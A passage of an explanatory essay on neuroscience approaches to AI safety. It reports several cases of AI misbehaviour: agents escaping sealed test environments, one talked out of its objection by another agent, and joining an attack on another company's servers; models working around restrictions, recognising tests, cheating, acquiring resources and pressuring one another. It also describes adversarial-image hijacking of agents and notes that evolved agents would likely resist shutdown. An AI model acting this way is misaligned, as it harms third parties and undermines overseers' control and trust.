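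Behavioural data can also help against attackers, and can provide much of the benefit expected from brain data. In a 2023 experiment described in the roadmap, Drew Linsley and colleagues used ClickMe, a data set in which people click on the parts of a picture that matter for recognising it. They trained networks to attend to the same parts. The networks relied less on fine texture, better resisted attacks that limit the overall size of the change to the picture, and matched neurons in monkey IT more closely.

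For moral reasoning, the equivalent would be to have a language model write out its reasoning and ask people to correct it. The roadmap suggests this and notes that people find it easier to evaluate such reasoning than to produce it.

### Comparing the two in bits per second

Mineault and colleagues think researchers should collect neural data on a large scale only if it provides information that behaviour cannot, or more information than behaviour for the same money. To check the second condition, they compared how many bits per second researchers can get from each source. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

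| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech, average across languages | 39 |
| Implanted electrodes, decoding speech | 13.3 |
| Many kinds of visible behaviour, estimated limit | 10 |
| Implanted electrodes, moving a cursor | 8.0 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 6.95 |
| fMRI, identifying a picture | 3.2 |
| EEG, spelling | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movements | 0.09 |

The estimates for speech and for behaviour in general come from different studies, which probably count information differently. The roadmap also lists an EEG speller at 16.9 bits per second but gives it little weight. The speller makes letters flicker at different rates and detects which one a person is looking at, so it mostly recovers a choice the person could have typed.

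Only one relevant brain recording method exceeds the limit of 10 bits per second, and it requires surgery. fMRI comes within a factor of two of that limit but costs far more per hour than an annotator. Suppose, for illustration, that an annotator costs $20 an hour and a scanner costs $500. The annotator, at 10 bits per second, would provide 1,800 bits per dollar, while the scanner, at 6.95 bits per second, would provide about 50.

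The rates for brain decoding may also be too high, because many decoders include a language model that can guess words by itself. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, built a system that connected fMRI to Llama-3.2-1B and asked it to pick the next word a listener heard from 100 options. It was right 42.9% of the time. The standard formula for the information in each choice, with $N$ options and accuracy $P$, is

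$$B = \log_2 N + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

This gives about 1.9 bits per choice, or 0.9 bits per second with one choice per two-second scan. But when the team replaced the brain data with zeros, accuracy stayed at about 43%, so the language model accounted for the accuracy and the brain data added nothing measurable. This was a small university project with limited data, and its result doesn't carry over to the better decoders in the table, but it shows why a decoding rate means little without the same test.

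Most ratings carry far less information than the limit of ten bits per second, so a brain recording could still add a good deal. A rating from 1 to 4, like those in the moral-judgement scans, carries at most 2 bits, or 0.1 bits per second if reading and rating a story takes 20 seconds. Along similar lines, *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* argues that people who are already rating a model's answers could wear an EEG headset at little extra cost. Asking them to explain their ratings aloud would be cheaper. Speech also carries more information than any brain recording in the table, and it is already in words that a language model can learn from.

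Brain recordings could still add information that people can't or won't give when asked. One example is the involuntary error signal that appears in EEG when someone sees a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses this signal to train robots without interrupting the person watching. The signal is noisy, though, and many earlier systems of this kind had to be calibrated for each user.

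Hidden states such as deceit are a harder case. To train a decoder that recognises deceit, researchers need recordings in which they already know who was deceiving whom, and they can't rely on participants to tell them. Games can provide this information. In poker, for example, researchers can tell from the cards when a player is bluffing. The roadmap recommends recording people while they play poker, the negotiation game Diplomacy or text adventures that involve moral choices. As of April 2025, Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to tune a model on recordings from games.

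## Can the brain's values be worked out and given to an AI?

Recordings of people reading or listening show how a brain represents the world, but they reveal very little about what the person wants, which may matter more for safety. Some researchers therefore propose copying what makes people care about outcomes, either by inferring the brain's reward function from recordings and behaviour, by reverse-engineering the innate drives behind it, or by copying a whole brain, including its values. None of this work has yet produced a reward function that could be trusted in an AI system.

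### Working back from dopamine to reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that decides how much each event is worth. The agent also learns a value for each situation, or state. $V(s)$ is the total reward it expects from state $s$ onwards, with distant rewards counting for less. When the agent receives a reward $r$ and moves to the next state $s'$, it can check its expectation:

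$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards, and δ is the reward prediction error. The agent raises its estimate of $V(s)$ when δ is positive, meaning things turned out better than it expected, and lowers the estimate when δ is negative.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in a monkey's midbrain behave much like the reward prediction error, δ. The neurons fired a burst when the monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the burst moved to the light. If the juice then didn't come, the neurons paused their firing.

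If dopamine carries δ, researchers can rearrange the formula to find the reward:

$$r = \delta + V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

Suppose γ is 0.9, an animal moves from a state worth 4 to a state worth 5, and its dopamine neurons signal an error of 1.5. The reward was 1.5 + 4 − 4.5, or 1.0. In Schultz's experiments, the researchers chose the reward themselves and so already knew $r$. Using the formula to discover an unknown reward is harder, because it needs the two values as well as δ, and a wrong guess at the values goes unnoticed:

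| | One set of values | Another set |
|---|---|---|
| $V(s)$ | 4 | 3 |
| $V(s')$ | 5 | 3 |
| Inferred reward $r$ | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Prediction error δ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both columns fit the same dopamine recording, and they also fit the same behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best course of action unchanged. (In the table, Φ is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second.) This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since an AI that perfectly maximised either reward would act the same way. It is more dangerous that the recordings contain no prediction errors for states the animal never entered, because an AI with unusual abilities would enter many of those.

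The formula also treats reward as one number that depends on events in the outside world, but a real reward's value also depends on the state of the body. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed this in 2013 with rats that had learned to associate a lever with a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats turned away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that made their bodies crave salt, and the next time the rats saw the lever, they approached and nibbled it. They had never tasted the salt in that condition, so the lever's value had changed without any new prediction error.

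Many rewards also shrink as the animal gets more of them. In a 2014 model by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, the reward is how much closer an event brings the body to its ideal state. If the ideal energy level is 10 and the drive to eat is the squared distance from it, a meal that adds 2 units gives an animal at level 4 a reward of 36 − 16 = 20. The same meal gives a reward of 4 − 0 = 4 at level 8, and 0 − 4 = −4 at level 10. A researcher who saw the meals but not the animal's energy level would find three different rewards for the same food.

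Different dopamine neurons also carry different signals. In mice, those that project to the rear of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, respond to threats and teach the animal to avoid them. What counts as rewarding also changes over a lifetime. A male mouse that has never mated will often attack pups, but a few weeks after mating the same male will care for them. An inferred reward function would therefore need to include hunger, hormones and age, most of which the recording equipment does not measure. In people, researchers can hardly measure dopamine from second to second, except in patients having brain surgery.

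### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and finds the best behaviour. Ng and Russell, who set out the first algorithms in 2000, pointed out that many reward functions always fit. For example, a reward of zero for every event explains anything an animal does, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

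Several rewards can explain the same behaviour. Algorithms choose among them by favouring simple rewards, or ones that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, but they can still pick the wrong one. Suppose a mouse always runs to the left arm of a maze, where it finds water in a warm, dark corner. It may want water, warmth, darkness or simply to go left. All four explanations fit its behaviour until someone moves the water. An AI trained on the wrong one would look fine in the original maze but could go wrong in a different one.

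Human mistakes make the problem harder. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it. Someone who keeps losing at chess might be a weak player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this, because a perfectly rational agent, a perfectly irrational one with the opposite wants, and an indifferent one can all be about equally simple explanations of the same behaviour. Researchers have to add an assumption about how people err that they cannot get from the data.

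Still, the method can produce sensible results in animals. In 2022 Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow applied it to mice exploring a labyrinth, some of them thirsty and some not. Their version lets rewards change over time, whereas most earlier versions assumed fixed rewards. It recovered a few maps of which places the mice found rewarding, and how strongly each map influenced them from moment to moment. These maps cover only one labyrinth and fall far short of a value system, but they show the method working on a brain whose rewards researchers only partly know.

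For the cortex, neuroscientists instead train artificial networks on candidate goals, such as naming objects or matching views of the same photograph while separating them from views of others, and see which network best predicts neural recordings. The same ambiguity arises here, since in 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues found that networks trained without labels predicted activity in the monkey visual pathway about as well as networks trained to name objects.

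Mineault and colleagues propose combining these methods with comparisons between species, which should help because each method leaves different possibilities open. The best-known comparison is between prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, and meadow voles, which do not. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues increased the number of receptors for the hormone vasopressin in one part of the meadow vole's forebrain, and the animals became more attached to a partner. But a 2023 study cast doubt on a similar account of the hormone oxytocin, because prairie voles bred without its receptor still formed pairs. Since biologists can misjudge the causes of pair bonding in voles after decades of work, it will take a great deal of evidence to establish the causes of fairness in people.

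### Reverse-engineering the innate drives

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay thought researchers could start from the drives that all mammals share. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), they divide human values into those inherited from earlier mammals, those added by human cognition, and those built up over thousands of years of culture. For the inherited values, they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who used electrical stimulation deep in the brain to identify seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They suggest that an AI that started with some of these systems would have goals that people could recognise.

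The proposal gives little detail on how a drive to play or to care becomes a number in an AI's training. It also depends on contested findings. Some psychologists, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, dispute the idea that emotions are a fixed, innate set. In 2018 Sarma, Hay and Adam Safron sensibly recommended a systematic effort to replicate the key experiments before anyone built on them.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has the most developed account of how innate drives could shape a mind. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume by his estimate. It starts with almost no knowledge, like a neural network with random weights. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus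 and brainstem, and evolution wired most of it in advance. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, describes the learning subsystem as able to learn almost anything, with the steering subsystem determining what it has to learn.

Brain-cell surveys are roughly consistent with this. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain sorted about four million cells into some 5,300 types. The lower parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, had many closely related types of neuron, while the cortex and its neighbours had fewer, more distinct ones. We would expect this pattern if evolution had built many small special-purpose circuits in the lower parts and a general learning machine in the cortex and its neighbours, though other histories could also produce it.

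Byrnes's hardest problem is how genes could make someone care about a friend's bad news. The steering subsystem can detect simple things such as a blow, a sweet taste or perhaps the outline of a face. It has no concept of friendship or of losing a job, because those exist only in the learning subsystem, in a form that differs from person to person and that the genes cannot anticipate. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a sketch he published in 2024, he proposes a way around this:

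- Part of the learning subsystem constantly learns to predict the steering subsystem's own signals. People flinch before a ball hits them because these predictors have learned what comes before pain.
- The predictors also respond when a person imagines somebody else's pain, since the two situations share features. The steering subsystem then receives a faint version of a distress signal.
- Other signals indicate that the person is thinking about someone else, and whether that someone is a friend or an enemy.
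- The steering subsystem combines these. It produces a negative reward if a friend is suffering and a positive one if an enemy is.

Byrnes calls this the compassion/spite circuit. In 2025 he split its output into four kinds of reward, each with its own everyday effects. One is a reward for others' approval, which he thinks leads people both to follow norms and to seek status. The circuit is a hypothesis based on existing neuroscience and everyday observation, and nobody has yet found it in a brain.

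Byrnes wants this knowledge because he expects future developers to build agents that learn much as brains do, unlike today's language models, and not to know what reward function to give them. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), he writes that he still does not know what would happen if someone gave an AI something like human social instincts. He also considers planting good desires directly into a trained system, and thinks both plans have severe problems that may have no solution. For 2026 he intended to write example code for reward functions and training environments and to work out which parts developers could test in advance.

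In July 2026 Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* still called the drives only "a possible jumping-off point". *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published on 4 December, restates the threat model he has worked from since 2019. His programme has made the question much clearer, and he is unusually frank about its weak points, but its output so far is mostly essays. Training even a simple agent on the proposed circuit would show whether the circuit produces anything like compassion.

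### What hunger has to do with it

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test in environments that were meant to be sealed. They broke out and began to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Before running code there, one agent wrote that they should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent urged it to continue, and it dropped the objection.

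Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and a co-author of the roadmap, starts from this incident in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). He says an AI knows about a harm if any of its internal representations carry that information, and cares about the harm if the information affects its behaviour. By these definitions, the agents knew about the harm but did not care about it. He thinks this is a likely result of how companies train language models, first on a vast amount of text and then with a small amount of training in good behaviour. In animals, by contrast, a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

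Hunger is a good case because biologists understand its circuit fairly well. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate one type of hypothalamic neuron in mice that had recently eaten. Activating only about 800 of these neurons, out of some 70 million in the brain, made the mice eat voraciously within minutes, without any training. A small group of cells can evidently redirect what the animal has learned about finding food.

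Zador's distinction is useful because researchers can test it. They can look for a representation of harm inside a model, alter it and see whether the model's actions change. But by his definition, "did not care" is a little too strong for the Hugging Face agents. One hesitated, and a few walked away. Their knowledge of harm affected their actions, but weakly enough that another agent could talk them out of acting on it. So the property worth copying would be how well a want persists despite argument and competing goals.

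Hunger also shows that a drive can stay strong without serving its purpose. People eat sweeteners that satisfy the taste for sugar without providing its energy, and they use contraception to have sex without having children. They also fast for religious or political reasons. In evolutionary terms these are failures of control, even though the drives remain as strong as ever. A developer who installed a hunger-like drive to avoid harm would have to make sure that a clever system could not satisfy the drive without avoiding harm.

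The roadmap's evolutionary curriculum is meant to build such drives in the order they evolved. Agents would start with the problems simple animals face, such as finding food and avoiding danger, and move on to social life. Each new ability would have to work alongside the drives already in place. Zador and colleagues had earlier proposed measuring progress with an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam as skillfully as a real beaver.

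Natural selection favours survival, reproduction and winning contests over resources, so agents that evolved under similar pressures would probably resist being switched off. Developers could design the environments to reward cooperation instead, but then the guarantee of safety would come from their design, not from evolution. They would also have to take large shortcuts, because Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that repeating the computation of animal evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations, roughly 10²⁰ times as many as Bartoldson's team used to train its record-setting image classifier.

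### Copying the whole system

A copy of a complete brain would contain its values even if nobody understood them. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives three reasons why such copies, called whole-brain emulations, might be safer than other advanced AI. People would have a better idea of what an emulation could do, because they know what humans can do. It would inherit human motives. And the transition to machine intelligence would probably be slower, since emulations would need a lot of hardware and could not easily redesign themselves.

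Bostrom doubted all three. Knowing someone's abilities does not tell you what they will do with them, and power or an imperfect copying process could distort human motives. He worried most that emulation research would succeed only in part. Developers might learn how the cortex learns and use that to build brain-like AI long before they could copy a whole person. In Byrnes's terms, such an AI would have a learning subsystem without the steering subsystem that gives people their social instincts.

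In May 2024 about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders met in Berkeley to discuss whether brain emulation could arrive in time to help. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes two broad approaches. High-fidelity emulation maps the brain's physical structure in fine detail and simulates it. Low-fidelity emulation trains a model on recordings and behaviour until it acts like the original. The roadmap makes the same division between its biophysically detailed models, which are high-fidelity, and its embodied digital twins, which are low-fidelity. A team would train such a twin to predict an animal's next brain activity and movement from what came before, then let it control a simulated body.

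The state of animal models in 2026 gives an idea of the distance left:

- **Worm.** The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. A 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence simulates 136 of those neurons in a realistic body, which wriggles through virtual fluid toward food. But in 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the real worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often spread in ways that models based on the wiring diagram failed to predict. Some of the signals travel as chemicals released outside the synapses.
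- **Fly.** In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron has the same electrical properties and only the connections differ. It correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed this kind of brain model connected to a simulated body that walks, grooms and feeds. The brain model supplies only simple commands, and separate controllers move the legs.
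- **Rat.** In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated rat's body in the same way as real rats that they had filmed. The network's activity predicted activity in the real rats' motor cortex and striatum better than any measurement of the movements did.

None of these models has values of its own in the sense that matters here. The fly simulation does not get hungry. The researchers chose the rat network's goal by rewarding it for matching a real rat's posture, and it would copy the rat whether the rat was running toward food or away from a cat. The worm results suggest that a wiring diagram may be least informative about the circuits needed for AI safety, because the hypothalamus works largely through hormones and other chemicals that the diagram leaves out.

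Detailed brain simulations are quickly getting larger. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated an entire mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation ran about 32 times slower than a real cortex and did not include the brainstem.

Cost is the main obstacle to mapping a human brain. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping one mouse brain with electron microscopes would cost $7.5 billion to $21.7 billion. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so mapping it at the same cost per cubic millimetre would take $20 trillion to $59 trillion. The low end is about two-thirds of what the United States economy produces in a year. Much of the expense comes from correcting mistakes software makes when it traces thin nerve fibres through millions of images.

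Optical methods might avoid most of this. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which makes details that were too small before visible under an ordinary light microscope. They also label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, a barcode that makes it easier to recognise the same fibre further along. The roadmap reports hopes of bringing a human map below $1 billion this way. That would cut the cost by a factor of at least 20,000, and nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain with these methods. Andrew Payne, who co-wrote the roadmap, is from E11 Bio, which develops the barcoding technique, so the estimate comes partly from someone with a stake in the technique.

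Mineault and colleagues expect a detailed simulation of the whole brain to be many years away and very inefficient to run. They also warn that a copy of a brain could behave in unintended ways if some of its physical details were wrong, or simply because its experiences differed from the original's, just as genetically identical twins can lead very different lives.

Researchers have built digital twins of mouse and monkey visual cortex, but not of a value system in a person or any other animal. Such a twin would predict how the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to any situation and what reward follows. Building one for a mouse would require recording many small, deep groups of neurons at once, over months instead of hours, while tracking hormones, hunger, sleep and social life. In people, fMRI blurs those groups together, and surgeons rarely have a reason to put electrodes there.

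### Should an AI have human values?

The obvious objection to these proposals is that people are dangerous. The roadmap raises this objection, and notes that even choosing an exemplary person to copy, such as Gandhi, leads to hard questions about identity and values. It proposes copying only selected traits, such as cooperation, and suggests that this would be easier if researchers copied what a circuit computes rather than the physical circuit.

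This approach depends on how well the good traits can be separated from the others, and experiments with mice point both ways. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's group found a type of neuron in the front of the hypothalamus that controls parenting. Activating these neurons in males that would normally attack pups stopped the attacks and made the males groom the pups. That looks like a drive someone could isolate and copy. In the same year David Anderson's group studied another set of hypothalamic neurons in male mice. Weak stimulation made the males try to mate, and strong stimulation of the same neurons made them attack. Copying those neurons to get one behaviour would also copy the other.

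Copying only the computation helps because a designer can edit it. In Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit, for example, a designer could make the reward for another's suffering always negative, so that the AI treats no one as an enemy. But people stay honest partly because others enjoy seeing cheats punished, so a society of agents without spite might be easy to exploit. The roadmap also proposes copying theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, which nurses need to comfort patients but swindlers also need to choose convincing lies.

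Good behaviour also depends on the surroundings. *Alignment is social* (2025) argues that getting self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others is the basic alignment problem of every human society. If laws, reputation and the power of other people cause much of this good behaviour, copying the drives alone would leave out their influence. Byrnes's biggest concern about his own plan is similar. He suspects that human social instincts have the effects we like only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives among people who can stand up to it, for as long as it runs. An AI that thinks much faster than people and can copy itself would meet none of those conditions.

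In reply to the general objection, Byrnes argues that at least a few people turn out wise and kind, so the drives can produce such a mind. He adds that if people can steer the world to a good future, AIs that are sufficiently like people should be able to as well, and if people can't, the future looks bad whatever anyone builds. The argument is fair as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the AIs being "sufficiently like" people. The record of what people do with their values comes from a world in which nobody has ever had overwhelming power over everyone else for long. The same drives also produce cruel people, and a developer who copied one mind a million times would be relying entirely on how that mind turned out.

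An AI may also be safe without human values. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that alien motives need not make an AI dangerous, as long as they lead it to behave safely in the situations it actually meets where it could do serious harm. An AI that refused to deceive people or seize power would meet this standard, even if its reasons were nothing like a person's. Carlsmith concedes that some worries remain. An AI with long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its rules fail to forbid, or pretend to have safe motives during training. Human-like drives would not rule out either, since people often exploit loopholes and hide their motives from employers.

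## Can neuroscience deliver in time, and at a price, for frontier models?

Researchers have to measure the brain's features before they can copy them, and AI is improving much faster than the instruments that measure brains. These instruments are also expensive, and critics doubt that the results so far have much to do with how frontier models go wrong.

### Recording neurons against adding computers

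According to the roadmap, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while AI computing power doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, computing power grows by a factor of about 75 to 1,350 in the time it takes the number of neurons recorded with electrodes to double. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months, which is within the roadmap's range.

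| Recording method | Time to double | Growth in AI computing if it doubles every 10 months | Every 7 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 5.2 years | 75 times | 480 times | 1,350 times |
| Imaging | 1.6 years | 4 times | 7 times | 9 times |

This gap matters most for proposals that need a lot of neural data, and fine-tuning on brain recordings is the clearest case. A fixed amount of fMRI data helps larger speech models less, so the recordings would have to grow with the models just to stay useful. An idea from neuroscience doesn't need more recordings as models grow, but it can take decades to put to use. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats one cell at a time, and their findings shaped the design of convolutional networks. It took about twenty years for anyone to build such a network and another thirty for one to beat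 all its rivals at recognising photographs.

A sensory digital twin lies somewhere in between. A much more accurate core might need 100 times as many neurons, each recorded for 100 times as long. If researchers had to record all those neurons at once, a 100-fold increase would take about 35 years with electrodes and 11 with imaging. But they can pool sessions and animals, so spending more can shorten the wait. The imaging trend will also reach the limit of the mouse cortex, which has about nine million neurons. Jeffrey Demas and colleagues recorded up to a million across a mouse's cortex in 2021, and at 1.6 years per doubling, researchers would cover that gap in five years. After that they would have to improve speed, depth and recording time, or move to animals with bigger brains.

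How long neuroscientists have depends on whose forecast is right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. At that rate, this takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, which would move the range to roughly August 2027 to December 2028, although they expect growth in computing and staff to slow. Both are known for aggressive forecasts, and this is one. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and he had all expected slower progress than occurred.

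If Lifland and Kokotajlo are right, superintelligence will arrive before electrode recording capacity doubles, and only research on existing brain data could help. In 2025, Steven Byrnes, whose work on innate drives appears in the previous section, gave a range of 5 to 25 years for the arrival of superintelligence. Electrode capacity would roughly double in 5 years and grow about 28-fold in 25.

Past projects suggest that neuroscience can meet ambitious targets, though slowly. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) revisits predictions that leading neuroscientists published in a 2014 book. The Allen Institute in Seattle had promised atlases of cell types, connections and responses to stimuli, and it delivered them and made them freely available. Mineault concludes that a detailed roadmap with a budget and an organisation behind it can generally reach its goals, "especially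 on decades-long timelines". This is encouraging for the roadmap he led, but decades may be too slow for frontier models.

Mineault's counterexample is the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate brains in detail that planned to spend a billion euros over ten years. Its founder, Henry Markram, had told an audience in 2009 that a hologram of a simulated brain could speak to them in ten years. He lost control of the project in 2015, and it turned partly to building software and databases. Mineault blames an unwieldy consortium of more than a hundred institutions, overpromising, and the decision to rely on simulation before tools existed to measure a brain's details. Anyone funding detailed brain models for AI safety would have to avoid the same mistakes.

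### Could AI speed neuroscience up?

AI already does some of the work in neuroscience. Software traces nerve fibres through microscope images, and digital twins can replace some experiments on live mice. AI systems can also write analysis code and search the literature. Mineault credits AI for some of the field's better atlases, tools and models.

But an animal still has to recover from surgery and learn its task. Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about computers applies here. If AI can speed up a share $p$ of a project by a factor $s$, the whole project speeds up by

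$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose analysis and writing take 60% of a five-year project and AI makes them ten times faster. The project would then take about 2.3 years. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the project would still take two years. This is a useful gain, but AI research benefits more because nearly all of its experiments run on computers. So AI could speed up neuroscience and still leave it further behind AI research.

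The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. It covers how neuroscience and AI grew apart and where they might still meet. In the magazine's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have ideas to offer AI in the long term. That order is fine for medicine but a problem for safety, because the most dangerous AI systems may arrive before neuroscience can help make them safer.

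Faster neuroscience may also fail to bring understanding. If models that predict brain activity don't help explain it, AI could keep improving digital twins of the brain without anyone learning which of the brain's features make it robust or kind.

### What the work costs and who pays

The proposals differ greatly in cost. Training a small classifier on existing recordings takes a few hours on one GPU. Repeating the fMRI experiments with captions or object labels in place of brain responses would need only public recordings and modest computing.

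New recordings cost far more. Universities typically charge $500 to $1,000 for an hour of fMRI, so the 14,000 hours of imaging that Stanford plans would cost $7 million to $14 million at those rates, excluding staff. A microscope for imaging neurons in a living brain costs several hundred thousand dollars. Monkeys have also become expensive. The price of a long-tailed macaque for drug testing rose from a few thousand dollars to more than $20,000 during a shortage that began with the Covid-19 pandemic. Each animal in an electrode study also needs surgery, months of training and years of care.

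Mapping circuits costs even more. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent about $100 million on MICrONS, a programme that recorded the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and then mapped their connections. Wang's team used the mouse mapped in that programme. Mapping a whole mouse brain by the same methods would cost billions.

US agencies pay for most of this research, and their budgets vary widely from year to year. The BRAIN Initiative, the main federal programme for new ways to record and map brains, received $680 million from Congress through the National Institutes of Health in 2023, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, none of it for AI safety. Mineault describes the mood at the initiative's August 2026 meeting as febrile.

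Private funders that do have AI safety in mind are much smaller. Besides the Amaranth Foundation, which released the roadmap, they include the Astera Institute, which has supported Byrnes since August 2022, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that runs regular calls for brain-based safety projects. Foresight's call gives no sums, but its past grants give an idea of the work it funds. One is seed funding for a much larger project to measure how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* turns its inputs into outputs. Another funds silicon nanoparticles that would make living brain tissue scatter less light, so that microscopes could see deeper. Others support a report on human brain emulation, an X-ray method for mapping connections, and a study of whether brain-computer interfaces could help people oversee AI in real time. Most of these projects build tools or make the case for building them,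 and would affect an AI system only after several further steps.

Reliable figures for other alignment research are scarce because AI companies do not publish comparable budgets for their safety teams, but two public funding calls from 2025 give a sense of scale. Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, offered $40 million for technical safety research, and the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million alignment fund. A single programme on the scale of MICrONS would have cost about $40 million more than both combined.

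That comparison would be decisive if the money came from the same budget, but most of it doesn't. Governments and medical donors pay for brain recordings because they want treatments, and according to the roadmap, large investments would benefit neurotechnology and medicine even if they did little for AI safety. That is a good reason for a health agency to invest, but a donor who cares mainly about AI risk has to ask what the extra money would change. For that donor, paying neuroscientists to show adversarial images to animals they are already recording, or to release their data in a form AI researchers can use, looks like better value than paying for the recordings themselves.

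### Do today's failures have anything to do with perception?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from small image classifiers, but the failures that alarmed people in 2026 were of another kind. In October Anthropic described cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. OpenAI's November safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs than before that the model could tell a test from real use. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes the summer's incidents, in which groups of AI agents cheated on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and pressured one another. Its examples were chosen to support the case that nobody should build superhuman AI, but OpenAI itself has acknowledged the largest incident, the attack on Hugging Face.

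An agent that works around a restriction has usually read it correctly, so better vision would not have stopped it. Only the roadmap's proposals about values and drives address this kind of failure, and they have almost no experimental support. The work on vision has the most evidence, but it addresses a failure that has caused less trouble so far.

Defenders of the vision work can reply that AI agents now read screens, and an attacker can put a picture on a screen. In a 2025 paper, Chen Henry Wu and colleagues tested agents that carry out tasks on websites by altering a single image on a page, such as a product photograph, too slightly for people to notice. The image took up less than 5% of the page, but the agents pursued the attacker's goal instead of the user's in up to 67% of attempts. The same year, Lukas Aichberger and colleagues showed that a small altered patch on a computer's screen,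 for example in the wallpaper, could make an agent controlling the computer take harmful actions.

Adversarial images are a real threat to frontier systems, but that does not make brain data a good defence against them. Wu's team let the attacker change each colour value by up to 16/256 of its range, about 60 times the budget of 0.001 at which Dapello's monkey-trained network showed its largest gain. The V1 front end gave no protection at a budget of that size. Adversarially trained image encoders, which McDonald and colleagues have already put into models that answer questions about pictures, are much closer to what such agents need. An attacker can also hijack an agent more simply, by putting plain-text instructions on a web page.

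The leading laboratories seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind's safety teams, whose work includes human oversight, interpretability, causal reasoning, risk assessment and control of misbehaving models. None of the teams is dedicated to brain data, although DeepMind helped tune vision models on people's similarity judgements.

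The best example of a brain-inspired idea applied to current language models uses no brain recordings. Foresight has funded work on self-other overlap, the tendency of some brain areas to respond similarly to a person's own experiences and to someone else's. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to make their internal activity more similar between prompts about the model itself and prompts about another character. They then told the models that a character wanted to steal from them and would ask which of two rooms held the valuable object. Fine-tuning reduced how often one model with about seven billion weights pointed the thief to the wrong room from 73.6% to 17.2%, and two larger models improved even more.

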